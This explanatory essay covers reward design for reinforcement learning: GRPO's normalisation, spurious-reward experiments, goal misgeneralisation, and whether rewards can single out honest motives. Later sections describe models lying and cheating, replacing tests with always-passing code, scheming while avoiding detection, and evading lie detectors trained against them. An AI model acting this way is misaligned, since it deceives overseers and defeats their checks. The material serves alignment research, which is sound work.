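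The weights come from a person's choices between imaginary trips. If the person would rather pay $5 than arrive ten minutes later, the program rules out every combination of weights that implies the opposite. It picks each question so that the answer eliminates a large share of the remaining combinations, which keeps the number of questions small. It makes up the trips itself, so it needs neither a simulator nor a trained policy.

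Shi and Knox object to shaping because it tends to build in the designer's ideas about how to do a task. Their only concession to the learner is in a variant of the procedure for designers who lack full information, which lets the designer add shaping terms if the reward gives too little signal to learn from. They report no experiments, so it is unclear how often a learner could manage without such terms. The bird that ate fewer than two worms did poorly even though its reward expressed its designer's objective perfectly.

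The two approaches can be combined. The methods of Sorg and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both require a trustworthy measure of what the designer wants, but neither provides a way to obtain one. A reward derived from stated objectives could serve as that measure, while the learner trains on a separate reward suited to its limits. The designer could then judge every new version of the training reward against the same standard.

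### When the learner changes

A reward tuned to one learner needs retesting whenever the designer changes the algorithm, discount factor or model size. Booth and colleagues' rankings suggest that earlier results may be a poor guide to which reward will work best after the change. Repeating the humanoid search for a new algorithm would take another 40 training runs per task.

Testing the old reward takes less work than repeating the search, and sometimes the old reward will still work. In a task where a two-jointed arm swings its tip above a line, Sorg and colleagues gave the learner value estimates of varying coarseness. About the same reward, based mainly on the height of the tip, worked best at every level, though it didn't help at the coarsest. The rewards for the dark room and the fan also transferred well. When the two birds swapped rewards, each did nearly as well as before. These rewards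 may have transferred because they encourage something general, such as avoiding places the learner cannot predict, but two small grids are weak evidence for that.

A reward adjusted to a learner's limits needs the most careful check when the learner becomes stronger. The best reward for the bird with the hidden worm had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions it had not taken recently. This reward helps a bird that cannot remember where it has looked to search well for food. But for a bird that could see the worm and plan the whole route, most of the available reward would come from varying its actions, and it might eat less than it would with the designer's plain objective. Sorg and colleagues expect special rewards to help less as learners become less limited, so a designer who upgrades the learner should first try removing the extra rewards.

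## How does the update rule change what a language model learns from a reward?

To predict the effect of changing a reward's size, a designer must know what the algorithm does to the reward before updating the model. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training language models on right-or-wrong marks, rescales every reward by comparing it with the rewards of other answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO, one of the policy gradient methods that Booth and colleagues tested, that needs less computing power. PPO estimates advantages with a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO instead compares each reward with the group's average. Training with GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.8% to 51.7%.

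### From eight marks to an update

The model first writes $G$ answers to one prompt (64 in the original experiments), and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the answer gets the same advantage $A_i$, so a correct answer's wasted steps gain as much support as its useful ones.

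Suppose the group has eight answers, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong answer earns 0. If only one answer is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The correct answer's advantage is $0.875/0.331 \approx 2.65$, and each wrong answer's is $-0.125/0.331 \approx -0.38$.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
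|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in group |

The last step limits how far the model can move. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The algorithm maximises, for each token,

$$\min\left(\rho A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right)$$

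where "clip" replaces any $\rho$ outside the range with the nearest end of it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops pushing the update once it has become 20% more probable. A token that started at 50% reaches this limit at 60%, and one that started at 1% reaches it at 1.2%. Tokens with negative advantages stop pushing after a 20% fall. Just after the model has written its answers $\rho$ is 1, so clipping matters only if the program makes several updates from the same batch. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch. It also penalised the model for drifting away from a reference version of itself, a term that several later studies leave out.

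### When a bigger reward changes nothing

Suppose a designer considers one prompt especially important and sets the reward for a correct answer to it at 10. If one answer in eight is correct, the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 3.31, so the advantage is $8.75/3.31 \approx 2.65$, the same as before. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the advantages unchanged. To give the prompt more weight, the designer has to multiply the advantages after dividing by the standard deviation or use the prompt more often.

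When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is 0, so the size of the rewards doesn't help either. This may have happened to Sagtani and Garg's model.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also weaken a penalty. The earlier scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-c$ for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold for guessing at 90% when $c = 9$. If seven of the eight answers abstain and one guesses, a right guess has an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whether $c$ is 1 or 9. Guessing is then favoured whenever it succeeds more than half the time, so a model that is right 60% of the time learns to guess more. If the algorithm only subtracted the mean, the two advantages would be 0.875 and −7.875 when $c = 9$, and the threshold would be 90% again. Under GRPO, the size of the penalty still has some effect in groups that contain all three kinds of answer,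 but the designer's threshold no longer holds exactly.

A tiny bonus can influence learning as much as correctness does. If the designer adds 0.01 for a short answer, and all eight answers in a group are wrong but only one is short, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as the only correct answer in another group. *EFRame* (2025) warns that side rewards for length or format dominate in this way when all the answers are right or all are wrong, and it uses plain right-or-wrong rewards where possible.

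### Longer wrong answers and harder questions

GRPO's original formula also averages over the tokens in each answer. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets −0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets only −0.001. This favours long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the right ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions, wrote longer and longer answers as training went on. Many people took the growth as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues also found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divided by the length of the answer, although PPO's objective does not include this step.

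*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found separate evidence that learning from wrong answers makes outputs longer. A simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong answers than when it learned only from right ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a different effect, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. If $p$ is the model's success rate on a question, subtracting only the mean gives an average update that follows the gradient of $p$. In a large group the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so dividing by it gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Raising $p$ from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. The algorithm therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ across questions, instead of the average success rate that the designer's rewards specify.

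*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes very easy and very hard prompts as getting larger advantages than prompts the model solves half the time. This is true of the rare answer. When one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer when four are correct. But the average size of the advantage across all eight answers is 0.66 with one correct answer and 1 with four. Without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, these averages would be 0.22 and 0.5, so the division narrows the relative gap between hard and medium prompts but does not reverse it.

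Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. They compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the rewards had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test questions much shorter, and its accuracy was similar to GRPO's. Because the comparison removed both divisions at once, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

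A designer may want extra weight on hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated 6,000 questions with a group size of eight, taking the starting difficulties from a real collection of mathematics problems. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 99% in 150 steps and made relatively faster progress than Dr. GRPO on questions near the extremes of difficulty. However, each simulated question had its own parameter, so practice on one could not help or harm another, whereas in a language model it can.

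Switching to Dr. GRPO also makes reward sizes matter again. If a designer gives a reward of 10 instead of 1 on an important prompt, the change has no effect under GRPO but makes the advantages ten times as large under Dr. GRPO.

### Training on coin tosses

The update rule cannot add information about which answers are right, so it was surprising when *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported large gains from rewards that contained no such information. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, with GRPO for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training.

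| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, on a single training question | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

To get the wrong answers for this experiment, Shao and colleagues took the model's most common answer to each training question and kept the questions where that answer was wrong. They then rewarded the model for repeating it. Many of these answers were close to the right one, so the reward could still have reinforced mostly sound work.

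The gain from the coin toss is harder to explain. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, so if most of the answers the coin toss rewards are right, most of those it penalises are right too, and the advantages average zero. The gain therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers being right. In a further test, reward chances of 0.1%, 30%, 50% and 70% all led to similar gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds, while a chance of zero left the model unchanged.

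The gains did not carry over to every test or to most other models. On AIME 2025, a contest whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models. Wrong-answer rewards still helped general-purpose Qwen2.5 models but almost never helped Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. The OLMo models improved significantly only when the rewards were correct.

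### Python without a computer

Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to how Qwen2.5-Math-7B already answered problems. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and, unable to run it, predicted the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with rewards decided by coin tosses, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. With correct rewards, the share also rose at first, but then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

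To test whether the habit was a cause, the researchers made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This alone raised its accuracy by 15.0 points but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen mathematics models. When the researchers stopped rewarding answers with code, the box reward no longer produced a gain, but the wrong-answer reward still did on MATH-500, so the habit explains only part of the effect.

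One OLMo model, by contrast, wrote code in 98% of its answers and did worse with code than without it. The box reward made this model worse, but it gained 8.9 points when Shao and colleagues rewarded only boxed answers without code. Whether a format reward helped therefore depended on which habit it strengthened.

### Does clipping create the signal?

A habit can grow under random rewards only if something favours it, and Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping does. Clipping stops positive advantages from raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20%. A token that starts at 90% can never reach that limit, but one that starts at 1% reaches it at 1.2%, after which negative advantages can still lower its probability. Random updates that would otherwise cancel out can then favour common tokens over rare ones, and so favour whatever the model tended to do before.

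Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by switching clipping off and, separately, by making only one update per batch so that clipping never applied. Random rewards added about 21 points with clipping but produced no reliable gain without it, though a few runs improved by chance. The abstract of their February 2026 revision emphasizes this explanation more than the original did.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used the same settings and came to the opposite conclusion. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and by their calculation the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping made. This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because under random rewards the unclipped part pushes in both directions and averages out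 over many steps, while a small correction that always points the same way can accumulate. The training runs are better evidence. Both groups saw unclipped runs that improved, so clipping can't be necessary for a gain.

In Chen and colleagues' runs, clipping made the model's answers less varied, while training without it made them more varied, and accuracy could rise in either case. Clipping also kept training stable. Without it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy in 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150.

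Chen and colleagues suggest that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training questions. They show that if $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, marking at random instead of accurately reduces the expected support for the correct answers by $n(G-n)/G$. For 16 answers, the reduction is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or two are correct, so the formula alone does not separate strong models from weak ones. The reduction also equals all the support that accurate marks would have provided, so it can explain why a strong model has less to lose but not why it improves.

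### Leaked test questions

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. If it has memorised the answers, training may just make it more likely to recite them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, contrasts Shao and colleagues' account with work that found Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The same work found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean set of problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for this explanation using three kinds of misleading reward, including one that rewards every wrong answer and no right ones.

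Chen and colleagues reply that contamination can't fully explain the gains, because the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may also have seen the test and did not improve in the same way. But the Llama model that did improve came from models that also showed signs of contamination. Their results suggest that contamination alone is not enough for a gain, but they don't show that a model can improve without it.

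*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers in the model that it links to a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. It selected its cases by counting a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

Wrong rewards can also do damage. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model entirely on wrong answers that the model had produced. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct answers because it could already produce the wrong ones easily. Its accuracy suffered, but a designer who watched only the reward would have missed this.

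### Same answers, same rewards, different models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the remaining differences between learners. It compared two versions of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of general training and one after a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. Both learned from the same stored answers and random rewards, on newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked into their training data. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs, with accuracy in per cent.

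| Who wrote the answers | Who learned | Start | Average gain | Best final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from each set of answers. Both learners received the same lucky and unlucky answers, so Chen and colleagues' account of accidental rewards cannot explain why their gains differed. It is safer to rely on the averages than on the best of 16 runs, because identifying the best run requires the correct answers that the rewards left out.

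In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. A model that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. With random tokens alone, it never rose above 23%. Meaningless questions cannot have taught it any arithmetic, so it may have learned to use what it already knew more consistently. Mao and colleagues accept that the change could be no more than a better way of choosing words.

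They also followed OLMo-2 through its training. An early version gained less than 1 point on average from either correct or random rewards. At the end of general training, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random ones added 4.3. In the next version, random rewards added 26.8 points, but this gain was not stable. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and was above 10 in only three.

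Given these results, leaked questions probably don't explain every gain from random rewards, but they may still explain much of the gain on MATH-500. According to *Checking the Checkers*, it is still unclear whether clipping, leaked questions or model strength explains the gains, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### How much of a gain belongs to the reward

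Before setting reward sizes, a designer needs to know whether the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, whether it divides by the answer's length, and how many updates it makes from each batch. Implementations of the same algorithm may differ on these points, as the five PPO implementations show. Running the advantage calculation on a few invented groups takes minutes and would show that a reward of 10 has the same effect as a reward of 1 if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

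Crediting a gain to the reward is harder, because the pretrained model may already have been able to do much better. Liu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard prompt format and 69.0% with the bare question. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues reported that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Training with random rewards brought the model to about 70.8%, barely above its untrained score on the bare questions. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat good prompting of the untrained model before anyone claims that it improved reasoning.

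The improvement attributed to correct rewards depends heavily on the baseline. Training with correct rewards raised the model's score to 78.5%, which is 29.1 points above its starting score, about 9.5 above its score when prompted with only the question, and 7.7 above its score after training with rewards assigned by coin toss. Only the last two comparisons come close to isolating the effect of the rewards being correct, and neither does so exactly.

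The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing a reward on several model families and including random rewards as a control. The control needs several runs. When Mao and colleagues trained one version of OLMo-2 with random rewards, it gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, but most of that gain came from four runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. A designer who had seen only one of the other four could easily have concluded that random rewards do very little, and credited all of a later improvement to the real rewards.

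## Can a reward for behaviour single out the intended motive?

A control with random rewards helps show whether the real rewards improved a model's behaviour, but not what the model will do when its situation changes. That depends on its *motive*, which here means whatever in the trained system determines which outcome it pursues among those that always occurred together in training. The term implies no feelings. For example, if full bins always had lamps above them in training, the rewards could not show a designer whether a robot was heading for the bins or the lamps.

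### The coin and the end of the level

Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced the same fault in a real agent trained to play CoinRun. In this platform game, a character starts at the left of a computer-generated level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The researchers trained the agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it often went past the coin and continued to the right-hand end. Their 2022 paper calls this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but the intended goal does not.

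The coin is worth 10 points. Over 1,000 training levels, an agent that heads for coins and an agent that heads right can each collect 10,000 points, so the reward does not favour either. If the designer moves the coin in 20 of those levels, the agent that heads right loses at most 200 points. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only a few per cent of training levels made the failure much less common. The change was small, but the designer had to know which two goals to separate.

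The agent was a small network that learned the game from scratch, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in modern language models. It also does not show whether the agent was trying to reach the end of the level or just had a habit of moving right.

### What a reward strengthens

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that trained agents do not, in general, try to get reward. He was writing mainly about policy gradient methods such as PPO. Like Minsky, he describes reward as strengthening whatever computations led to it. He calls an agent a "reward optimiser" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

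Suppose a person presses a button to send a reward whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active just beforehand recognise rubbish, steer the arm and open the grip, so the update strengthens those. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, and that pressing it would make further presses more likely. On Turner's account this gives it no reason to press, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek updates. A robot that wants the rubbish cleared even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would turn the robot into one that cares about buttons. (Whether real learners tamper with their rewards is a separate question.)

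Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to the policy that earns the most reward, which seems to contradict this. Turner replies that the proofs assume an agent that tries everything, and that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. For example, a drug on the other side of the world might be extremely rewarding, but a person who never takes it does not learn to travel there for it.

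Training selects as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward, such as heading for lamps, as it does for high reward itself. This answers another objection, that training selects agents for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want reward. Turner adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and most people do not have that as their aim.

The reasoning above is an argument about how learning works. The CoinRun experiment is consistent with it but is a weak test, because the agent in it probably could not represent the reward as separate from events in the game.

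### When reward does become the goal

Steven Byrnes, who called for a field of reward function design, expects planning agents to behave differently. In *Perils of Under- vs Over-Sculpting AGI Desires* (2025), he imagines an AI that works like a human brain. It predicts where each possible plan would lead and scores the prediction with a learned *value function*, which represents what it wants. After each experience, the learning algorithm changes the value function to match the reward more closely. If the reward function contains an error that the agent can exploit, continued learning makes the agent increasingly want to exploit it.

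That pull works only on experiences the agent has had. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become addicted. Cigarettes might be rewarding, but he has never tried one, so his brain has never updated on that reward. An AI with enough foresight could protect its motives in the same way, which would be good if the designer liked those motives and bad otherwise. In the discussion under *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes adds that most algorithms produce a reward-maximising agent after unlimited time in a finite environment that the agent has fully explored, and that outside those conditions the result depends on the algorithm.

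He and Turner therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Turner accepts that an idealised planner would seek reward, and he suspects that whether an agent does so depends on how much of its computation goes into searching through plans while it runs. A planner is most likely to pursue the reward if it keeps learning and has already encountered the situations in which the reward and the intended goal differ.

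Language models complicate Turner's argument in another way. His robot had no thoughts about reward, so training could not strengthen them. But a language model has been trained on a lot of text about rewards, graders and training before reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons about what the grader will score highly and then scores well, the update may strengthen that reasoning. In a 2025 note, Turner acknowledged that he had overlooked this possibility and that experiments would have to determine whether it happens.

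Redwood Research's *The Behavioral Selection Model* treats reward-seeking as one of several possible motives. A motive tends to survive training if it leads to behaviour that causes training to reinforce it. Reward-seeking meets this condition, and so can a collection of habits or an almost arbitrary long-term goal that the model pursues by scoring well for now. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that some motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. It also claims that AI systems are starting to show signs of such motives.

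It is hard to infer a model's motive from its cheating. Byrnes wrote in *“Behaviorist” RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* (2025) that models trained on verifiable rewards had often lied and cheated, and he mentioned OpenAI's o3. But a model that replaces software tests with code that always reports success could be pursuing the reward, the passing result or the grader's approval, or it could be repeating a habit. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the model in new situations where they would lead to different choices, as in the test levels of CoinRun. When cheating is rewarded, the task's instructions may also affect which of these motives or habits is strengthened, which is the idea behind inoculation prompting.

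### A penalty for lying or for getting caught

Moving the coin worked because the levels that separated the two goals rewarded the intended one. Byrnes argues that with deception, the situations that separate being honest from not getting caught reward the wrong goal. He calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on the learner's outward behaviour and the state of the world, as nearly all current rewards do. A behaviourist penalty for lying is also a penalty for being caught lying.

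Suppose a model answers 100 questions and could earn an extra point on each by lying. A grader can detect lies on 95 of the questions and deducts 10 points for each lie it detects. A model that never lies gains nothing, and one that always lies gains 100 points but loses 950. A model that lies only on the five questions the grader can't check gains 5 points, and raising the penalty to 1,000 would not change that. Adding more varied questions does not help either, because an honest model and one that only avoids detection answer differently only where the grader can't detect a lie, and on those questions lying earns more.

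The model has to be able to tell which five questions are safe to lie about. If it can't, each lie has an expected value of $1 - 0.95 \times 10 = -8.5$ points, and it does best by being honest whatever its motive. Byrnes is concerned with much more capable learners, which could work out when they are being watched. He expects such a learner to *scheme*, that is, to act cooperatively while looking for a chance to do serious harm undetected.

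One response is to set traps, situations in which the learner seems to be unobserved but loses points if it misbehaves. Byrnes compares this to a prisoner who tries to escape several times and is punished each time. If a riot later leaves the gate open and the guards gone, nobody would expect him to stay in his cell. The punishments taught him which attempts fail, but he still wants to leave. Byrnes supports using traps to check a system, but does not expect them to give it better motives.

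Byrnes suspects that a learner would pick up "don't lie if you might be caught" before "don't lie", even though the second rule is simpler, because other people's annoyance at a discovered lie is easy to observe. He points out that reinforcement learners already handle exceptions of this kind. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost is bad unless the ghost has turned blue.

In a 2022 passage that Byrnes quotes, Paul Christiano hoped for a reward function that becomes smarter along with the learner. Byrnes takes this to mean AI assistants that help catch deception, and concedes that they might stop a learner of similar ability from getting very far. Raising detection from 95 questions to 99 would cut the gain from lying in the example from 5 points to 1. The reward would still favour lying on the one remaining question, but a real learner might never find so small an advantage. Byrnes accepts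 that reinforcement learning often misses the best strategy, so his argument shows which way the reward pushes the learner but not where training ends up.

Chatbots trained on human feedback do not appear to be plotting to seize power. Byrnes thinks this is because their abilities came mostly from imitating text, and developers kept the later reinforcement learning from changing the models much. He predicts that this protection will weaken as reinforcement learning supplies more of a model's ability, but he reports no experiment that tests this.

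### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes instead proposes a reward that depends partly on the learner's internal state. If the reward function could reliably detect when the model was trying to deceive, it could deduct 10 points for every lie, including those the grader missed. A model that lied on the five unchecked questions would then gain 5 points and lose 50.

A reward can depend on the learner's internal states and still be unsafe. Curiosity bonuses depend on what the learner finds new, and Byrnes thinks they make the problem worse. He is interested instead in human compassion. In a thought experiment in *Perils*, a supernatural being offers him a small treat for his wife if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens, and nobody will ever find out. He would refuse, and he says the thought of their suffering is unpleasant in itself, much like stubbing a toe.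 He hypothesises that the brain's reward system responds to the thought, so the act brings negative reward even when nobody could catch him.

But evolution could not build a detector for the thought of a suffering alien. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses a simpler case to explain how the brain might manage without one. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a large spider, but not one that reacts to knowing that an unseen spider is nearby, because that knowledge depends on concepts each person learns.

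Suppose that seeing a spider brings a reward of −10, and that the brain generalises only *downstream* of the reward, in its predictions of what will be good or bad. When a person closes their eyes with a spider in the room, the situation resembles seeing a spider, so they expect −10. But the visual circuit is inactive, so the actual reward is 0. If each experience halves the error, the prediction goes from −10 to −5, then −2.5, then −1.25. The person soon learns that they can avoid the negative reward by closing their eyes.

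When generalisation happens *upstream* of the reward, a learned model predicts the circuit's reaction from the person's thoughts, and this prediction can trigger the reaction. The thought of a hidden spider then produces a real negative reward, perhaps −8. The value function has nothing to unlearn, because the predicted and actual rewards agree.

The upstream model must not learn from the visual circuit's inactivity, or it would fade in the same way. For compassion, Byrnes proposes that the brain updates its model of other people's presence only when someone is physically there to see, hear or touch. The model still triggers reactions at other times. This would explain why people don't gradually learn that harming absent friends carries no penalty. The drawback is that a person who panics at the thought of harmless spiders may still panic after thousands of encounters, because nothing corrects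 the reaction.

In *Notes on Technical Alignment via Human-Like Social Drives* (2026), Byrnes distinguishes two such rewards. *Sympathy Reward* comes from thinking that a friend feels good. *Approval Reward* comes from thinking that someone you admire feels good about you, and it also works when you only imagine them watching. He believes Approval Reward leads people to take pride in being honest or helpful even when they are alone.

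These are hypotheses about the brain, supported mostly by everyday examples. One reader of *Perils* objected that they overstate the role of innate drives. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and watched them suffer without much concern, so the reader attributed much of modern morality to culture and explicit reasoning. If the reader is right, copying the drives into a machine would leave out much of what makes people considerate.

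### Whether the detector stays reliable

An artificial version needs a detector that reads the learner's activations, the numbers inside its network. Training on such a detector is controversial because an update that lowers the deception score may not make the model less deceptive. It can instead change how the model represents deception so that the detector no longer recognises it. In that case, the designer also loses a tool for auditing the model. In *In (Highly Contingent!) Defense of Interpretability-in-the-Loop ML Training* (2026), Byrnes agrees that this risk makes the straightforward method a very bad idea for language models.

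Byrnes thinks a brain-like design could avoid the most obvious form of the problem by storing beliefs and desires separately. The detector would read the beliefs and the reward would update only the desires, so no update would directly rewrite the representation that the detector relies on. A week after publishing the post, he added a correction. If the learner already has one plan for deceiving people that triggers the detector and another that does not, the reward will still make the undetected plan more common, even though the separation prevents the reward from directly creating that plan.

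Today's language models have no such separation. Readers suggested restricting the updates to parameters responsible for desires, though nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters. *Training on Interpretability Probes Is Bad in Proportion to…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the danger depends on how far a model can disguise the relevant features without damaging its reasoning, and on how strongly training favours the behaviour the detector is meant to catch. Another post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends studying these methods but treats whether leading companies should use them as a separate question. Using them could spoil the tools those companies rely on for safety checks.

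Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tested the concern in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They trained language models on preferences labelled with the help of a lie detector. Training with GRPO, which lets the model try out new answers, could produce models that evaded the detector and were deceptive more than 85% of the time. GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. An algorithm that learned from a fixed set of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

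The detector therefore stayed useful under some conditions but failed when there was more exploration and weaker detection, as expected from the example with the five questions. The experiment used the detector only to produce labels, so it doesn't show what would happen if the reward came directly from the learner's changing activations.

A reader of Byrnes's 2026 post mentioned a more encouraging result, in which researchers trained a hallucination detector together with a small add-on to a language model. The model became more cautious in its claims without any other training for caution. However, this change in behaviour does not show that the detector would stay accurate if the model earned rewards for satisfying it.

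### Fitting motives too closely or too loosely

Even with a reliable detector, the designer has to decide how long the reward should keep changing the learner's motives. If it continues indefinitely, the motives fit the reward ever more closely, including its mistakes. If it stops early, the learner keeps motives that may have been only roughly right. Byrnes calls these problems *over-sculpting* and *under-sculpting*.

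Stopping learning after a fixed time would work if a learner acquired the intended motive first and the reward's errors later. Byrnes doubts this order, since he expects a learner to acquire "don't get caught" before "don't lie". The compassion mechanism stops only certain updates in certain situations, and the learner otherwise continues to learn.

Freezing a motive locks in whatever the learner happened to want at the time. A more serious problem is that the concepts in the motive keep changing as the learner discovers more about the world. Suppose a designer makes an AI value "human flourishing" and then blocks further changes to that value. When a new technology satisfies some parts of that idea and violates others, a person can consult their own reactions. Byrnes argues that the AI would lack those reactions and might extend the concept in ways people would find plainly wrong. The reader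 who raised the history of slavery disagreed here too, noting that models such as Claude Opus already reason about fairly unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions they acquired in training.

Byrnes thinks the penalties studied by Laidlaw and colleagues do not resolve this, because they limit how far a learner's behaviour departs from familiar situations. He wants to limit changes in the learner's motives while leaving it free to invent new plans. In 2026 he still described the choice as one between two unacceptable options.

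### One reward under strong optimisation

A more general objection is that no single number is safe for a powerful enough learner to maximise. Skalse and Abate's results concern goals that a scalar reward cannot express, but this objection applies even when the reward expresses something sensible. A powerful learner will find the cases where the reward differs from what its designers intended.

In *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025), Byrnes argues against a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton. In their example, a user asks for help with fitness, and a neural network builds a reward from measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjusts it according to the user's feedback. Byrnes replies that an AI could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker or by forcing the user to exercise, and could get good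 feedback by making threats. If every available combination of measurements has a flaw like these, choosing among them more cleverly does not help.

This argument from examples does not prove that every scalar reward fails, and Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists. But he applies the same reasoning to his own ideas. A powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward might keep everyone permanently drugged, because that would maximise pleasure. He hopes that Approval Reward would counteract this by making the AI value honesty and respect for people's wishes. The two rewards would still add up to one number, and nobody knows what weights would produce a good balance.

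A reader of *Reward Function Design* proposed changing the shape of the reward instead. If $w$ is the amount of resources the AI receives, its reward would be

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly it avoids risk. With $\alpha = 1$, a certain payment of 5 units is worth 0.993, and no amount is worth more than 1. A 99% chance of seizing everything is worth at most 0.99, so an AI that valued resources in this way would take the payment. The reader regards this as a nearly complete answer, because it would work whatever the AI wanted to buy.

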